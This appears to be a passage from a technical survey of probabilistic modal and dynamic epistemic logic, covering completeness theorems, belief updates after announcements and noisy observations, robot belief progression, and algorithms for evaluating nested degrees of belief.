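1. Replace each formula Pr(φ) by a new atomic sentence p_φ of Łukasiewicz logic, and leave the connectives outside Pr unchanged.
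2. Translate every instance of the probability principles in the same way, and add the results to the premises. A conclusion is provable from the original premises exactly when its translation is provable from the enlarged set in Łukasiewicz logic.
3. Make the enlarged set finite, because Łukasiewicz logic is complete only for finite sets of premises. With finitely many atomic sentences, there are only finitely many sentences up to logical equivalence, so one representative of each is enough. Two atomic sentences, for example, give 16 representatives.
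4. If the conclusion is not provable, completeness of Łukasiewicz logic supplies truth values that give every premise the value 1 and the conclusion a lower value.
5. Let the probability of φ be the value of p_φ. Since the translated principles all have the value 1, these numbers obey the laws of probability and form the required model.

The theorem is therefore that a formula is provable from a finite set of premises exactly when it has the value 1 in every model where the premises do.

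The theorem fails for infinite sets of premises. Let ψⁿ be the strong conjunction of n copies of ψ. If ψ falls short of 1 by d, then ψⁿ falls short by nd, until it reaches 0. Now take as premises φ → ψⁿ for every n. If they all have the value 1, then either ψ is 1, or ψⁿ is 0 for large n and so φ is 0. In both cases the conclusion "¬φ or ψ", with the weak disjunction, has the value 1. But the first N premises alone do not imply this conclusion, because they all have the value 1 when φ is 1/(N+1) and ψ is N/(N+1), while the conclusion has only the value N/(N+1). Dubois and colleagues mention that completeness can be restored by adding a rule with infinitely many premises or by allowing infinitesimal truth values.

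One can also add a constant for every rational number from 0 to 1, so that a formula can state that a probability is at least, say, 0.6. In the example, one can then prove for every N that the conclusion has a value of at least N/(N+1), but not that it has the value 1. Hájek proved that the provable lower bounds always come arbitrarily close to the best possible bound, even when the set of premises is infinite.

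From a finite set of lower bounds on degrees of belief, the system of Dubois and colleagues can always derive the best lower bound on another degree of belief. They doubt whether it can, but their completeness theorem guarantees it. The best bound is the solution of a linear programming problem with rational coefficients, so it is rational and the language can express it.

### Comparison with linear inequalities

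Baldi, Cintula and Noguera (2020), in *Classical and Fuzzy Two-Layered Modal Logics for Uncertainty*, compare this logic with Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo's logic of linear inequalities, without nested probabilities. They translate each logic into the other so that a conclusion follows from premises exactly when the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises.

The translation relies on a theorem by Robert McNaughton. For any linear expression with whole-number coefficients, some Łukasiewicz formula has the same values as the expression, except that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. The translation of an inequality t ≥ c uses the expression t − c + 1, so the formula has value 1 exactly when the inequality is true.

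The cut-off at 1 makes some obvious translations wrong. For example, (Pr(ψ) ⊕ Pr(ψ)) → Pr(φ) does not express "φ is at least twice as likely as ψ". If φ has probability 1 and ψ has probability 0.6, the strong disjunction is 1 instead of 1.2, so the formula has the value 1 although the claim is false. The formula Pr(ψ) → (Pr(φ) & ¬Pr(ψ)) is a correct translation, because it has the value 1 exactly when Pr(φ) is at least 2Pr(ψ).

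Negation requires the operator △, which turns every value below 1 into 0. If an inequality narrowly fails, its translation might have the value 0.9, and its Łukasiewicz negation would then be 0.1 instead of 1. With △ in front, the translation has the value 0 and its negation has the value 1.

Adding multiplication extends the method to polynomial inequalities, including statements of independence. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo had axiomatised such inequalities only by reducing them to the theory of the real numbers, and a later direct axiomatisation used an infinitary rule. The translation gives a finitary system. Cintula and Noguera (2014) prove a completeness theorem for two-layer logics that also covers other measures of uncertainty and other pairs of logics.

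All these results depend on keeping the layers apart, so they do not cover beliefs about beliefs.

### Completeness for Riesz modal logic

In Riesz modal logic, one averaging operator ◇ can stand inside another. Furber and colleagues start from the usual laws for addition, multiplication by numbers, maxima and minima. They add the axiom that 1 is not negative and three axioms for the diamond:

- Linearity: ◇(rφ + sψ) = r◇φ + s◇ψ
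- Positivity: 0 ≤ ◇(φ ⊔ 0)
- Total weight: ◇1 ≤ 1.

An inequality φ ≤ ψ is short for the equation φ ⊓ ψ = φ. The logic also has one rule with infinitely many premises, the Archimedean rule. It lets one infer φ = 0 from the premises n|φ| ≤ |ψ| for every n = 1, 2, 3, …, where |φ| is the absolute value of φ. The rule excludes infinitesimals such as ε, since every multiple nε is less than 1.

These axioms for the diamond are enough because they describe averages exactly. Suppose there are finitely many worlds, and F is a positive linear map from quantities on them to numbers, with F(1) at most 1. Let the weight of a world be the value of F on the quantity that is 1 at that world and 0 elsewhere. No weight is negative because F is positive, and F(X) is the weighted sum of X's values because F is linear. The weights add up to F(1), which is at most 1. The Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem gives the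 same result for continuous quantities on a compact space, with a measure in place of the weights.

The completeness proof builds a canonical model, as in ordinary modal logic, but a world now assigns a real number to each formula instead of a truth value:

1. Treat two formulas as the same if the system proves them equal.
2. Take as worlds all the ways of assigning numbers to formulas that respect 0, 1, addition, multiplication by numbers, maxima and minima. By a theorem of Kōsaku Yosida, these worlds form a compact space, each formula is a continuous function on it, and formulas that are not provably equal differ at some world.
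3. At each world w, consider the map that takes φ to the number w assigns to ◇φ. By the axioms, this map is linear and positive and gives 1 a value of at most 1. It extends to all continuous functions on the space, because formulas approximate these as closely as one likes.
4. By the representation theorem, the map is the average under exactly one measure. Use this measure as the distribution at w.

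The value of every formula at w is then the value that w assigned to it. Therefore, if the system does not prove φ = ψ, the two formulas have different values at some world. So φ = ψ is provable exactly when φ and ψ have the same value at every world of every model.

The theorem covers only compact spaces with continuously varying distributions, which excludes, for example, a random walk on the real line. But the axioms also hold when the diamond averages bounded measurable quantities, so every provable equation is valid in such models too. Completeness also holds for this larger class, because adding models cannot make more equations valid.

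#### Searching for proofs

Equations are awkward for proof search because proving A = C may require finding an intermediate formula B and proving A = B and B = C, and there are infinitely many candidates for B. *Proof Theory of Riesz Spaces and Modal Riesz Spaces* (Lucas and Mio, 2020) replaces equations with hypersequents, which are lists of sums of formulas. A hypersequent is valid if the largest of its sums is never negative.

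Their main theorem is cut elimination, which means that anything provable can be proved without the rule that introduces an arbitrary intermediate formula. They use this to derive an algorithm that decides whether an equation is provable by turning it into a statement about addition and multiplication of real numbers. Alfred Tarski had already shown how to decide such statements. Lucas also checked the proofs with the Coq proof assistant.

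*Free Modal Riesz Spaces are Archimedean* (Lucas and Mio, 2021) shows that equations can be proved without the Archimedean rule. In a free modal Riesz space, two formulas are equal only if the other axioms prove them equal. Since such a space is Archimedean, whenever those axioms prove n|φ| ≤ |ψ| for every n, they also prove φ = 0. Valid equations therefore have finite proofs.

In *The logic of arithmetic Markov chains*, Lapenta connects Riesz modal logic with Łukasiewicz logic. The algebras of Łukasiewicz logic correspond to ordered groups, which have addition, maxima and minima but no multiplication by arbitrary real numbers. Lapenta extends this correspondence to algebras with a diamond and obtains a modal Łukasiewicz logic for random systems.

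The version of Riesz modal logic for degrees of belief, with atomic sentences and a diamond for each agent, also needs the axiom ◇1 = 1. Introspection has a simple equation,

◇(◇φ ⊔ ◇ψ) = ◇φ ⊔ ◇ψ.

In a finite model, this holds for all quantities φ and ψ exactly when the agent is certain of its own distribution. If φ and ψ are the same, the equation implies that the agent's expectation of φ equals the average of that expectation over the worlds it considers. If ψ is a constant equal to the agent's actual expectation of φ, the equation implies that the expectation is no higher at any of those worlds, so it must be the same at all of them. The theorem of Furber and colleagues does not cover these additions.

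## Changing the model when an agent learns something

A probabilistic Kripke model describes what agents believe at one moment. When one agent learns something, its degrees of belief change, and other agents' beliefs about those degrees may change too. Dynamic epistemic logic treats learning as an operation that turns one model into another, and its language includes formulas that describe the resulting model.

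### Public announcements

In a public announcement, everyone hears the same sentence at the same time, and it is common knowledge that they do. Jan Plaza published the first logic of announcements in 1989, without probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that his updates delete every world where the announced sentence is false. Kooi (2003), in *knowledge, chance, and change*, adds probabilities. He keeps all the worlds but removes every accessibility link to a world where the announced sentence A is false. Each agent that gives A positive probability then conditions on it:

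new μ_i(w,v) = μ_i(w,v) / μ_i(w,A) if A is true at v, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in the machine test someone announces that the result was positive. Bob drops w2 and w4, which gives him the distribution Alice already has, so his degree of belief in the fault rises from 0.2 to 9/13. Alice already gave "positive" probability 1, so her distribution stays the same. But her beliefs about Bob change, because his distribution has changed at the worlds she considers possible. She was certain that his degree of belief was 0.2, and she is now certain that it is 9/13. Both agents' degrees of belief are now common knowledge and, as Aumann's theorem requires, equal.

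### Reduction axioms

The formula [!A]φ means that φ is true after the announcement of A. One can evaluate it by building the updated model, but one can also rewrite it as a formula about the original model. The equivalences that allow this are reduction axioms. Under Kooi's definition, these hold at every world:

- [!A]p ↔ p, if p is atomic
- [!A]¬φ ↔ ¬[!A]φ
- [!A](φ∧ψ) ↔ ([!A]φ ∧ [!A]ψ)
- [!A]□_i φ ↔ □_i(A → [!A]φ)

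The first holds because an announcement changes beliefs but not facts. The last holds because agents afterwards consider only worlds where A was true.

We can derive the axiom for a threshold formula from the rule for conditioning. Suppose that agent i gives A positive probability at w.

1. B_i≥r φ is true at w after the announcement if the worlds where φ is then true have a new total weight of at least r.
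2. The worlds where φ is then true are the worlds where [!A]φ is true now. Only those where A is true keep any weight, so their new total is μ_i(w, A∧[!A]φ) / μ_i(w,A).
3. Multiplying by μ_i(w,A) removes the division.

So, when P_i(A) > 0,

[!A]B_i≥r φ ↔ P_i(A ∧ [!A]φ) − r·P_i(A) ≥ 0.

When P_i(A) = 0, Kooi leaves the distribution as it was, and the right side becomes B_i≥r [!A]φ.

For example, the axiom lets us use Bob's present probabilities to work out whether he will think a fault at least 70 per cent likely after hearing that the test was positive. He will if and only if 0.18 − 0.7 · 0.26 is at least 0. The result is −0.002, so he will not.

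The right side of the axiom compares two probabilities, so the language needs linear inequalities even if one only cares about thresholds. When r = ½ and φ is atomic, the right side means that A∧φ is at least as likely as A∧¬φ. No threshold formula expresses this, by the same argument that Demey and Sack used for P(p) ≥ P(q). *Dynamic Update with Probabilities* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi, 2009) describes a static language as in "expressive harmony" with the dynamic one when the static language can express the results of its own updates.

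Completeness then carries over from the static logic. The reduction axioms let us push each operator [!A] inwards, starting with the innermost, until it reaches atomic sentences and disappears. Every formula φ is therefore provably equivalent to some formula φ′ without announcements. If φ is valid, so is φ′, because the reduction axioms are sound. The static logic is complete, so it proves φ′, and φ then follows by the reduction axioms.

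This argument requires the static axioms to hold in the updated model, because it replaces formulas with provable equivalents inside announcement operators. Some static axioms do not hold there. For example, van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's axiom P_i(φ) = 1 → φ fails after a false announcement, because agents in Kooi's logic believe whatever is announced. Keeping this axiom requires allowing only true announcements, as Plaza did.

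### Sentences that become false when announced

Suppose that the machine is faulty and someone announces, "The machine is faulty, and Bob's degree of belief in that is 0.2." The sentence is true when Bob hears it, but hearing it makes him certain of the fault. The second half is then false, so he gives the whole sentence probability 0, even though the conditional probability of any sentence given itself is 1.

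The reduction axiom gives the right answer because it contains A∧[!A]φ instead of A∧φ. Here φ is A itself, and [!A]A is false at every world Bob considers, so his new probability for A is 0. If φ is only about facts, [!A]φ is equivalent to φ, and the new degree of belief is the ordinary conditional probability. Probability theory seldom deals with beliefs about beliefs, so the difference rarely appears there.

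Kooi mentions the view that such sentences only seem to change their truth value because they lack a date. On this view, Bob learned that his degree of belief was 0.2 before the announcement, and that remains true. Kooi finds it more useful to let sentences change their truth value. He leaves open the question of which grammatical forms allow a sentence to become false by being announced.

### When the source could have said something else

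Conditioning on an announcement can give the wrong answer if the speaker could have chosen between several true statements. Kooi takes an example from Casper Albers, in which agent b sees the roll of a fair die and may tell agent a that it is odd, that it is even, or that it is a multiple of three. Agent b says that it is even, and agent a must work out how likely a 6 is.

If b always reports whether the number is odd or even, the answer is 1/3. If b always mentions a multiple of three when there is one, the answer is 0. If b chooses at random between the true statements, b says "even" only half the time when the number is 6, so the answer is ½ / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1/5. Kooi's logic covers only cases where the source had to announce either A or ¬A, as when answering a yes-or-no question. The other cases need a model of how events come about.

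### Private and noisy events

Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki showed in 1998 that one can model an event the same way as a situation. An event model lists the events that may have happened, the conditions under which each can happen, and which events each agent cannot tell apart. The product update combines an event model with a Kripke model to produce a new model, in which each world is a pair (v,f), meaning that event f happened at world v.

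Van Benthem and colleagues add three kinds of probability:

- the prior probability μ_i(w,v), which agent i gave to world v beforehand
- the occurrence probability occ(v,f), which is the chance that event f happens at v
- the observation probability obs_i(e,f), which agent i gives to f being the event when e is what really happens.

The new probability of (v,f) is proportional to the product of the three:

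μ_i(w,v) · occ(v,f) · obs_i(e,f).

Dividing by the sum of these products over all pairs makes the new weights add up to 1.

The product update can build the model of the machine test from the two-world model that was too small to represent it. The two-world model has a faulty world of weight 0.2 and a sound world of weight 0.8, and the events are a positive and a negative result. Alice sees the result, so she gives observation probability 1 to the event that happens. Bob sees nothing, so he gives each event ½. The update produces the four worlds of the original model, with the right distributions for both agents. The last column of the table shows what happens if Bob instead glimpses the display and it looks positive to him, with observation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

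| New world | Prior × occurrence | Bob sees nothing | Bob glimpses the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| faulty, positive | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.404 |
| faulty, negative | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| sound, positive | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.180 |
| sound, negative | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.404 |

The glimpse raises Bob's degree of belief in the fault from 0.2 to about 0.42. His probability for a positive result is now about 0.58, not 0.8, because the update also accounts for how rare positive results are.

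An observation probability therefore measures the strength of the evidence, not the agent's final degree of belief about the event. The main example of van Benthem and colleagues blurs this distinction. A hypochondriac fears a disease that affects 1 person in 100,000. It makes a gland swell in 97 per cent of cases, and the gland never swells without it. He feels the gland and thinks "the chances are 50%" that it is swollen. The product update leaves his probability of disease at 1 in 100,000 and gives a swollen gland a slightly lower probability. But if he thought a swollen gland 50 per cent likely, he would have to think the disease at least as likely, since nothing else causes the swelling.

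Richard Jeffrey's rule sets the probability of the observed event to the stated value and leaves unchanged the conditional probabilities given that event and given its absence. With the stated value of 50 per cent, the hypochondriac's probability of disease rises to just over ½. In the machine test, setting the probability of a positive result to 0.8 gives Bob a degree of belief in the fault of 0.8 · 9/13 + 0.2 · 1/37, or about 0.56. Jeffrey's rule is suitable when the stated value already includes the agent's prior opinion, and the product update when it does not.

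The reduction method also works for the product update. The product of each occurrence probability and an observation probability is a constant, so a claim about probabilities after the event can be rewritten as a linear inequality about probabilities before it.

Aleatoric dynamic epistemic logic, introduced in 2019, applies similar updates to sentences that have odds instead of truth values. Learning the result of a die roll multiplies each world's weight by the chance of that result in that world, so it rules out only the worlds where the result was impossible. For the player with the four-sided or six-sided die, a second roll of 1 raises the weight of the four-sided world from 3/5 to 9/13.

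### Learning something one gave probability zero

Suppose Bob is wrongly certain that the machine is sound, although worlds with a fault are still accessible to him. Someone then announces that it is faulty. Bob cannot condition on this in the usual way, because he assigns probability zero to a fault and would have to divide by it. The table compares five conventions for handling this case.

| Convention | Bob's new probability for the fault | Drawback |
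|---|---|---|
| Leave the new probabilities undefined | None | Some formulas have no truth value |
| Keep the old distribution | 0 | Bob ignores the announcement |
| Give everything probability 0 | 0 | Even tautologies have probability 0 |
| Give everything probability 1 | 1 | "Not faulty" also has probability 1 |
| Use a conditional probability fixed in advance | 1 | The model must contain more information |

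Kooi keeps the old distribution, mainly because this makes the proof system simple, and he admits that there is no compelling philosophical reason for it. But his update still removes the accessibility links to worlds without a fault, so Bob now knows that the machine is faulty while giving the fault probability 0. This violates the consistency condition, under which an agent gives probability 1 to whatever it knows.

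Van Benthem and colleagues give everything probability 0. The axiom P_i(⊤) = 1 can then fail after an update, so provably equivalent formulas are not always interchangeable inside the update operator. When every probability is 0, an inequality a₁·P_i(φ₁) + … + aₙ·P_i(φₙ) ≥ b reduces to 0 ≥ b. The preprint (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi 2008) has 0 ≤ b, which must be a slip.

The last convention uses Popper functions, named after Karl Popper, which take conditional probability as basic. They obey the law

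μ(S∩T | U) = μ(S | T∩U) · μ(T | U).

If U is the set of all worlds and T has positive probability, this gives the usual definition of conditional probability. If T has probability zero, both sides are 0 whatever μ(S | T) is, so the modeller can choose the value of μ(S | T). For example, Bob might be certain that there is no fault, but give a positive result probability 0.9 supposing there is one. After the announcement, he is certain that there is a fault and gives a positive result probability 0.9.

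The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a product update that Baltag and Sonja Smets built on Popper functions in 2008. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the update gives priority to the new information. In 2016 it was still unknown whether their full language had a complete axiomatisation.

Popper functions are the best of these conventions for agents that can be certain of something false, since only they let the agent accept the news and still have coherent degrees of belief. If exact probabilities do not matter, ranks are enough. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, gives each world a whole number measuring its implausibility, and the agent believes what is true at all worlds of rank 0. Suppose a dry world has rank 0 and a rainy one rank 2. When the agent learns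 that it is raining, Camargo's preferred rule moves the dry world to rank 3 and then subtracts 2 from both. The rainy world now has rank 0 and the dry one rank 1, so the agent believes that it is raining.

### Robots with noisy sensors and actions

Researchers in artificial intelligence developed a parallel account for robots, whose actions also change the facts. Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Hector Levesque published the main version in 1999. They used the situation calculus, a first-order language in which a situation is an initial state followed by a history of actions. *Reasoning about Probabilities in Unbounded First-Order Dynamical Domains* (Belle and Lakemeyer, 2017) restates their account, in which an action multiplies a situation's weight by the likelihood of that action in that situation. The robot's degree of belief in a sentence is the total weight of the situations where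 it is true, divided by the weight of all the situations the robot considers.

Belle (2023), in *Actions, Continuous Distributions and Meta-Beliefs*, distinguishes noise in sensing from noise in acting. A robot sees its sensor's reading, but the reading may be wrong. When it acts, it knows which action it attempted but not which one it carried out.

Suppose a robot is one or two steps from a wall and gives each distance probability ½. Its sonar shows the true distance with probability 0.8 and the other distance with probability 0.2. A sonar reading of 2 concentrates the robot's beliefs, so it now gives probability 0.2 to one step and 0.8 to two. The robot then tries to take a step forward, which works half the time, and it cannot tell whether it moved. This spreads its beliefs out, with probability 0.1 for being at the wall, 0.5 for being one step away and 0.4 for being two steps away.

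Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque gave axioms but no separate semantics, which makes general questions about belief hard to settle. Belle and Lakemeyer therefore recast the account as a modal logic, DS. Its language has formulas for "α is true after action a" and for "the agent believes α to degree r", written B(α : r). The agent's state is a set of distributions, and B(α : r) is true if all of them give α probability r. Belle and Lakemeyer prove that an agent that believes α to degree r is certain that it does, even after any sequence of actions. An agent that doesn't believe α to degree r is also certain of that, unless it has observed something to which it gave probability zero, because it then has no degrees of belief, even in tautologies.

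#### Regression and progression

A robot that plans must work out what it will believe after a series of actions. One method, regression, rewrites a question about the future as a question about the start, as reduction axioms do. Let a and b be the robot's initial probabilities of being one step and two steps from the wall. After the sonar reading and the attempted step, its probability of being at the wall is 0.1a / (0.2a + 0.8b), which is at most 0.1 exactly when a ≤ b. So regression turns the question "Will the robot's probability of being at the wall be at most 0.1?" into "Does the robot now think two steps at least as likely as one?"

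The other method, progression, updates the belief state and discards the history. The robot stores the probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 and answers later questions from them. Regression avoids describing the new state but must work back through the whole history for each question, so there is good reason to use progression for a robot that runs for a long time. But the new state may be hard to write down. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter proved that describing it can require second-order logic, which quantifies over functions and properties as well as objects.

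In *On the progression of belief*, Liu and Feng (2023) solve the problem for a revised version of DS. They use an operator for "only believing", which specifies everything the agent believes and so implies what it does not believe. In DS, this operator works properly only before any action has occurred. In the revised logic, the progressed belief state is what the agent only believes after the action. For example, a robot might only believe that its distance is 1 or 2, with equal probability. If a perfectly accurate sonar then gives a reading of 2, the robot only believes that its distance is 2. Both states also include the robot's beliefs about how the sonar works. Liu and Feng also identify a fragment in which first-order logic is enough to express classical progression.

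These examples use a few discrete distances, but real sensors often have continuous errors. Belle's 2023 logic allows continuous distributions, but only over finitely many quantities. Liu, Feng and colleagues remove that limit in *Concerning Measures in a First-order Logic with Actions and Meta-beliefs*. Their logic can describe a robot's beliefs about infinitely many boxes, each with an unknown number of balls, after someone adds an unknown number of balls to them.

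## Computing the value of a formula in a given model

To compute the value of a formula in a given model, a computer only has to apply the truth clauses. It doesn't have to search for a model, as it would to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The computation takes time polynomial in the number of worlds, but that number may be enormous.

### Top-down and bottom-up evaluation

Shirazi and Amir's 2007 paper, *Probabilistic Modal Logic*, gives two exact methods. The top-down method follows the truth clauses directly. To evaluate B_i≥r φ at w, it visits each world accessible to agent i from w, evaluates φ there, adds up the weights of the worlds where φ is true, and compares the total with r. If φ contains another operator, the method repeats this from each of those worlds. If n worlds are accessible at every step and m operators are nested, it evaluates the innermost subformula up to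 n^m times. The running time is on the order of |q|·n^m, where |q| is the length of the whole formula.

The bottom-up method labels every world in the model with the truth value of each subformula, starting with the shortest. By the time it reaches B_i≥r φ, every world has a label for φ, so it only has to add up weights. If all the worlds in an information cell have the same distribution, one sum per cell is enough, and the running time is proportional to |q|·|S|, where |S| is the number of worlds. If every world has its own distribution, each needs its own sum over up to |S| worlds, which raises the running time to |q|·|S|².

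The table shows the bottom-up method for Bob's probability that Alice's degree of belief in the fault is at least one half.

| Label | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fault | true | true | false | false |
| Alice's degree of belief in the fault | 9/13 | 1/37 | 9/13 | 1/37 |
| B_Alice≥0.5 fault | true | false | true | false |
| Bob's probability for the previous row | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

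The last row is the sum of Bob's weights for w1 and w3, 0.18 + 0.08. The top-down method gets the same answer at w1, but it calculates Alice's degree of belief separately at each of Bob's four worlds, so it calculates 9/13 twice and 1/37 twice.

The bottom-up method also works for logics of averages, where the labels are numbers. To compute Bob's expectation of Alice's degree of belief, one skips the third row and averages the second row with Bob's weights, which gives 0.20.

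Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's algorithm starts from the whole formula, as the top-down method does, but stores the set of worlds where each subformula is true, so it never evaluates a subformula twice. They state a bound of |φ|²·|W|³ operations, where |W| is the number of worlds. Their proof supports a tighter bound of |φ|²·|W|², because it allows |φ|·|W|² operations for each of at most |φ| subformulas.

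Shirazi and Amir's poker example shows when each method is faster. In Texas hold 'em, a player who has seen the five cards on the board and her own two has not seen the other 45, so a single opponent may hold any of 45·44/2 = 990 hands. The opponent likewise considers 990 hands possible for the player. The top-down method therefore needs 990 evaluations for a formula with one operator, about 980,000 for two nested operators and about 970 million for three. With the board fixed, there are 1,070,190 ways to deal the two hands, and the bottom-up method labels all of them once for each subformula, however deep the nesting. The top-down method is about a thousand times faster for one operator, the two methods are roughly equal for two, and the bottom-up method is far faster for three.

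### Formulas about updates

Updates can enlarge the model during evaluation. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber adapt a puzzle by Lewis Carroll in which an urn contains one marble, equally likely to be white or black. Agent a looks at the marble while b watches, and a then adds a white marble. Agent b draws a marble without looking into the urn, and it is white. The problem is to find the probability that the remaining marble is white.

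Before the draw there are two worlds, each of weight ½, and the draw is equally likely to remove the first marble or the second. This gives four combinations, each of weight ¼. One is impossible, because b drew a white marble and so cannot have removed the first marble if it was black. The remaining marble is white in two of the other three, which have equal weight, so b assigns probability 2/3 to its being white. Agent a knows the colour of the first marble, and so is certain of the remaining marble's colour.

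Each update can multiply the number of worlds by the number of events, so ten updates with two events each can turn one world into 1,024. A program can save memory by generating worlds only when it needs them. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber prove that evaluation is PSPACE-complete if there are at least two agents and formulas can express a choice between updates.

### Sampling and thresholds

Before any cards are on the board, a player who has seen only her own hand considers about 2.1 billion deals possible against one opponent. Instead of checking them all, one can estimate her degree of belief in φ by drawing worlds at random from her distribution and taking the share in which φ is true. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent draws give a 95 per cent chance of an estimate within 0.01 of the true value, regardless of the number of worlds. *Factored Models for Probabilistic Modal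 Logic* (Shirazi and Amir, 2008) presents a sampling algorithm that reports a confidence level along with its answer.

A small error in the estimate matters little when we only need a number, but it can reverse the truth value of a threshold formula. Bob assigns probability 0.26 to Alice thinking a fault at least as likely as not, so B_Bob≥0.25 B_Alice≥0.5 fault is true. If we calculate Alice's degrees of belief exactly and sample only from Bob's distribution, an estimate from 1,000 draws falls below 0.25 about 22 per cent of the time, and the formula comes out false. With 10,000 draws, this happens about 1 per cent of the time.

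Programs that test thresholds by sampling therefore often leave a margin. PRISM, a program for checking properties of random systems, lets the user choose an "indifference region" from p−δ to p+δ around a threshold p. It then tests whether the probability is at least p+δ or at most p−δ, with a chosen limit on the chance of wrongly accepting either. If the true probability lies inside the region, neither is true and the limit does not apply. In Bob's case δ can be at most 0.01. If the number of draws is fixed in advance, halving δ requires about four times as many draws.

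Nesting makes the problem worse, because errors in the inner truth values shift the outer estimate. Suppose we also sample Alice's beliefs, with ten draws at each world we draw for Bob. After a positive result her degree of belief is 9/13, but there is about a 5 per cent chance that fewer than five of the ten draws show a fault, in which case we wrongly label the world "false". After a negative result, the opposite error almost never happens. As we take more draws for Bob, the estimate of his probability therefore tends to 0.26 · 0.947, or about 0.246, which is below the threshold of 0.25, and we become more confident of the wrong answer. Taking more draws for Alice fixes this, and a hundred per world are ample here.

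Taking more draws does not always make an estimate more accurate. If only 10 per cent of machines are faulty, a positive result gives Alice a degree of belief of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), which is exactly ½. The inner formula is true after every positive result, so Bob's probability for it is 0.18. But a sampled estimate of Alice's degree of belief reaches ½ only about half the time, however many draws we take, so the estimate of Bob's probability tends to 0.09. *Reasoning with models of probabilistic knowledge over probabilistic knowledge* (Shirazi, 2011) shows that sampling algorithms for such models converge under fairly relaxed conditions but may not otherwise.

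Nested expectations do not have this problem, which arises because a threshold can turn a small error in a probability into a change of truth value. To estimate Bob's expectation of Alice's degree of belief, we draw a world from Bob's distribution, draw a second world from Alice's distribution at the first, and record whether the machine is faulty there. Each run has a 0.20 probability of recording a fault, so the average over many runs tends to 0.20 even though we draw only once for Alice in each run. The sampling procedures of the aleatoric calculus work in the same way.

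### Compact descriptions

Listing every world is impractical for large models. Shirazi and Amir's 2008 paper represents a model with a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives each variable a probability conditional on the few variables that directly influence it. For the machine test, the network has an arrow from "fault" to "positive" and contains only the three original probabilities, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. With 50 unconnected machines, each with its own test, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) worlds, but the network contains only 150 probabilities.

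One of the paper's two exact algorithms uses ordinary inference in Bayesian networks and can answer only a limited class of queries. The other has no such restriction and uses variable elimination, which sums over one variable at a time instead of over whole worlds. For example, to find the probability of a positive result on the first machine, one adds 0.2 · 0.9 and 0.8 · 0.1. The other 49 machines contribute a factor of 1, so they can be ignored. But if many variables influence one another, the intermediate tables can become as large as the list of worlds.

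Models that unfold over time are another source of huge numbers of worlds. If a system has |S| states, it may have as many as |S|^d histories of length d. Huang, Luo and van der Meyden (2011), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge*, consider agents that remember everything they have observed. For each sequence of observations and each state s, their algorithm calculates the probability P_k that the agent has made the first k+1 of these observations and that the system is now in s. The next step is

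P_{k+1}(s) = Σ P_k(t) · T(t,s) if the agent's next observation fits s, and 0 otherwise.

The sum runs over all states t, and T(t,s) is the probability of moving from t to s. The agent's degree of belief in φ is the sum of P_k over the states where φ is true, divided by the sum of P_k over all states.

The algorithm stores these functions as decision diagrams, which test one true-or-false variable after another and merge identical parts. A table for "exactly one of a and b is true" has eight rows if it also includes an irrelevant variable c, but the diagram has only three tests and leaves c out. Huang and colleagues used the method to check two security protocols, including David Chaum's "dining cryptographers", which lets a group find out whether one of its members paid for dinner without revealing which one. The diagrams are not guaranteed to stay small. The method also requires all the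 knowledge and probability operators in a formula to belong to one agent, so it cannot evaluate Bob's beliefs about Alice's beliefs.

### Weighted model counting

Weighted model counting is a general way to calculate probabilities from a compact description. In this field, a "model" of a formula is an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true, so it corresponds to a world where the formula holds. Each atomic sentence and each negated atomic sentence has a weight. The weight of an assignment is the product of the weights of the atomic and negated atomic sentences it makes true, and the weighted count of a formula is the sum of the weights of its models. If the atomic sentences are independent, and each atomic sentence and its negation are weighted by their probabilities, the weighted count is the formula's probability.

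"Fault" and "positive" are not independent, but we can describe the machine test with two independent sentences. "Fault" has probability 0.2, and "correct", which means that the test gives the right result, has probability 0.9. "Positive" is then short for "fault ↔ correct". This formula has two models, one where both sentences are true and one where both are false, so its weighted count is 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.26.

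Algebraic model counting replaces addition and multiplication with any two operations that form a commutative semiring. Both operations must be commutative and associative, and the second must distribute over the first. For instance, if addition is "or", multiplication is "and" and every weight is "true", the count is "true" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The same algorithm can therefore answer both logical and probabilistic questions.

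Adding up the models one by one would take exponential time. Knowledge compilation first rewrites the formula as a circuit in which the alternatives of every "or" exclude each other and the parts of every "and" have no atomic sentences in common. One then gets the probability by replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication, in a single pass through the circuit. For "fault or positive", a suitable circuit is

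fault ∨ (¬fault ∧ ¬correct),

which gives 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.28. Simply adding the probabilities of "fault" and "positive" would give 0.46, because it would count the worlds where both are true twice. The circuit can be exponentially larger than the original formula, and building it can take exponential time, but one has to build it only once.

### Nested beliefs as repeated counting

In *Epistemic Modal Logic Meets Algebraic Model Counting*, Liu and Belle (2026) reduce questions about an agent's nested beliefs to a series of such counts. They start with a logic of only-knowing, which Hector Levesque introduced in 1990. The agent's state is a set of worlds, and Kφ, "the agent knows φ", is true if φ is true at all of them. Oφ, "φ is all the agent knows", is true if the set contains exactly the worlds where φ is true. If φ is "it is raining", Kφ allows the agent to also know that the shops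 are shut, but Oφ rules this out.

Let Σ, a set of sentences without operators, be all the agent knows. To decide whether a query follows, Liu and Belle's operator simplifies the query from the inside out:

1. Leave sentences without K unchanged.
2. For negations and conjunctions, simplify the parts.
3. For Kφ, first simplify φ to φ′. Then replace Kφ with "true" if Σ∧¬φ′ has no models, and with "false" if it has one.

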